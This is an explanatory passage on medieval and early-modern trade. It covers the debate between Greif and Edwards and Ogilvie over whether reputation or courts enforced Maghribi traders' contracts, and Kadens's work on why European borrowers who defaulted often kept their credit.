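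Edwards and Ogilvie suspected that papers from Muslim courts were missing from the storeroom because clerks wrote them in Arabic script, and the storeroom was meant for writings in Hebrew script. Greif replied that the storeroom also held many papers in Arabic script, and that Jews had mostly gone to Muslim courts to register contracts, not to sue.

On partnerships, Greif relied on Goldberg's calculation that about 75 percent of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders sold each other's goods without pay. The law gave merchants less protection against unpaid agents than against partners or paid agents. Greif says that Edwards and Ogilvie eventually accepted that formal friendships depended on reputation. This evidence is a strong answer to their argument, but it fits Greif's own model awkwardly, because an unpaid agent has no wage to lose. The wage in the model has to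 stand for the services that the agent received in return.

Lawsuits were also a poor remedy. Jewish courts charged no interest on late payments and had trouble pursuing people who moved away. One merchant formed a partnership around 1075, received neither accounts nor money from his partner, and did not take legal action until 1085.

### Outsiders and late news

Another objection was that the Maghribis traded with outsiders, whom the coalition could not discipline. Greif counted at most ten Muslim agents and partners in Edwards and Ogilvie's references, less than 2 percent of at least 550 associates. He contrasted this with Genoa, where 33 percent of the people in long-distance trade between 1190 and 1192 were foreigners or lived in nearby towns. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Genoese figure includes everyone from outside the city, while the Maghribi figure leaves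 out Jews from other groups.

Greif's position seems to have softened. In a passage from 1989 that Edwards and Ogilvie quote, he described an implicit contract under which "each coalition merchant will employ only member agents". In 2012 he wrote that merchants would use outsiders when the gain justified the extra risk, and that a few exceptions did not refute his theory.

Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news could travel fast enough to make the threat effective. Two brothers in Algeria, for example, wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders disputed what they heard, and some complained that rivals were spreading lies about them. Greif answered that not everyone had to hear about every fraud, as long as merchants could find out about an agent before hiring him. About 15 percent of the letters' content concerned other traders' behaviour.

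In the model, news of a theft lowers the wage needed even if it reaches only some employers. Suppose that only half of Boris's possible employers learn of his theft and refuse him, while the others would still hire him. If h is 0.5, c falls to 0.25 and the wage needed for one voyage falls from 10 to 5.91.

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein later questioned whether the traders needed a closed group. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), she argues that a small-world network can support trade between large numbers of distant people. In such a network, a few long-distance links connect many local clusters, so news can travel between almost any two people in a few steps. If this describes the Maghribis, their success is not evidence for Coleman's view that trust depends on closure.

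The two sides ended up closer than their language suggests. In the 2011 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some Maghribi traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif accepts that courts complemented reputation. They still disagree about how much courts and reputation each contributed, and about whether the Maghribis differed from European merchants.

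### Borrowers who defaulted and kept their credit

Merchants may also hear about misconduct and keep dealing with the person responsible. Kadens (2015), in *Pre-Modern Credit Networks and the Limits of Reputation*, studied lending in Europe between about 1200 and 1650, when coins were so scarce that nearly everyone bought on credit. When Thomas Frost of Hull died in 1421, he left about £76, and about £70 of that was money other people owed him.

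Lenders and traders asked shared contacts about strangers. In seventeenth-century France, a widow who dealt in secondhand goods refused to buy linen from a man she didn't know, then changed her mind when acquaintances told her he was safe to buy from. Lenders wanted to know whether other people lent to a borrower and whether he could borrow elsewhere to repay them. Existing debts could count in his favour because they showed that others had trusted him. A borrower with powerful friends could satisfy a lender on both points without having been especially honest.

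A missed payment was also hard to interpret. A borrower might pay on time, pay everything late, pay part of it eventually or never pay, and Kadens suggests that paying on time may not have been the most common outcome. Many borrowers couldn't pay until their own debtors had paid them, and a bad harvest or a slow messenger could delay a chain of payments. Suppose half of all borrowers are dishonest, and 90 percent of the dishonest ones and 60 percent of the honest ones pay late. A true report of late payment then raises the chance that a borrower is dishonest only from 50 to 60 percent.

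Some people kept their credit despite much worse records. In the fifteenth century, creditors pursued Jean de la Poterne, a Paris goldsmith and moneychanger, in a church court 16 times. He still had good credit because of his position in the city, where he had twice been an alderman. In seventeenth-century France, an innkeeper lent money to a notary who could not pay his rent, at first without security and later with a watch as security, which the notary never redeemed.

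These examples show that lenders did not always shut out bad payers, but not how often lenders refused them or what terms they demanded. The innkeeper's request for a watch suggests that the notary's record did count against him, much as a known cheat in Greif's model is more expensive to hire but can still find work. Kadens describes her argument as preliminary until historians do more archival work.

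Lenders also had other protection. Kadens's *What Kept Pre-Modern Credit Networks Afloat?* lists pledges, penalty bonds, lawsuits and sureties (people liable for the debt if the borrower did not pay). Lenders could have a debtor imprisoned, which put pressure on family and friends to pay. A surety resembles the friend who vouches for a borrower in the theory of social collateral, except that a lender could take the surety to court.

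### Substitute, complement and rival

The Maghribi evidence supports the idea that reputation can partly replace law. Merchants entrusted valuable goods to unpaid agents whom the courts could do little to control, so something other than fear of a lawsuit probably kept many agents honest. But the letters do not show how much the threat of collective punishment contributed. Many merchants dealt with each other for years, and the fear of losing one valuable partner could have been enough. In Greif's model, reputation can protect even a merchant who hires an agent only once, but none of the five cases clearly isolates that situation.

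The evidence that law and reputation worked together is more direct. Ya'qub had gone to court several times without getting his money from Yahya. He then asked the court to repeat his claim and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yahya reported that people turned on him when a letter arrived containing a power of attorney, which authorized someone to act for another person in the case. He wanted the judge to clear his name. Even a court that could not make an agent pay could help other merchants decide whom to believe, especially when late payment could result from either fraud or bad luck.

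Effective courts can also discourage gossip. A merchant who expects to win compensation from a dishonest agent has a reason to keep the fraud quiet, because the agent is more likely to be able to pay if others keep employing him. Greif offers this as one reason Genoese merchants shared so little information about each other's agents. It can't be the only reason, since one historian found the same silence in thousands of letters from a sixteenth-century Genoese family, written when, in his view, the city's legal system was ineffective.
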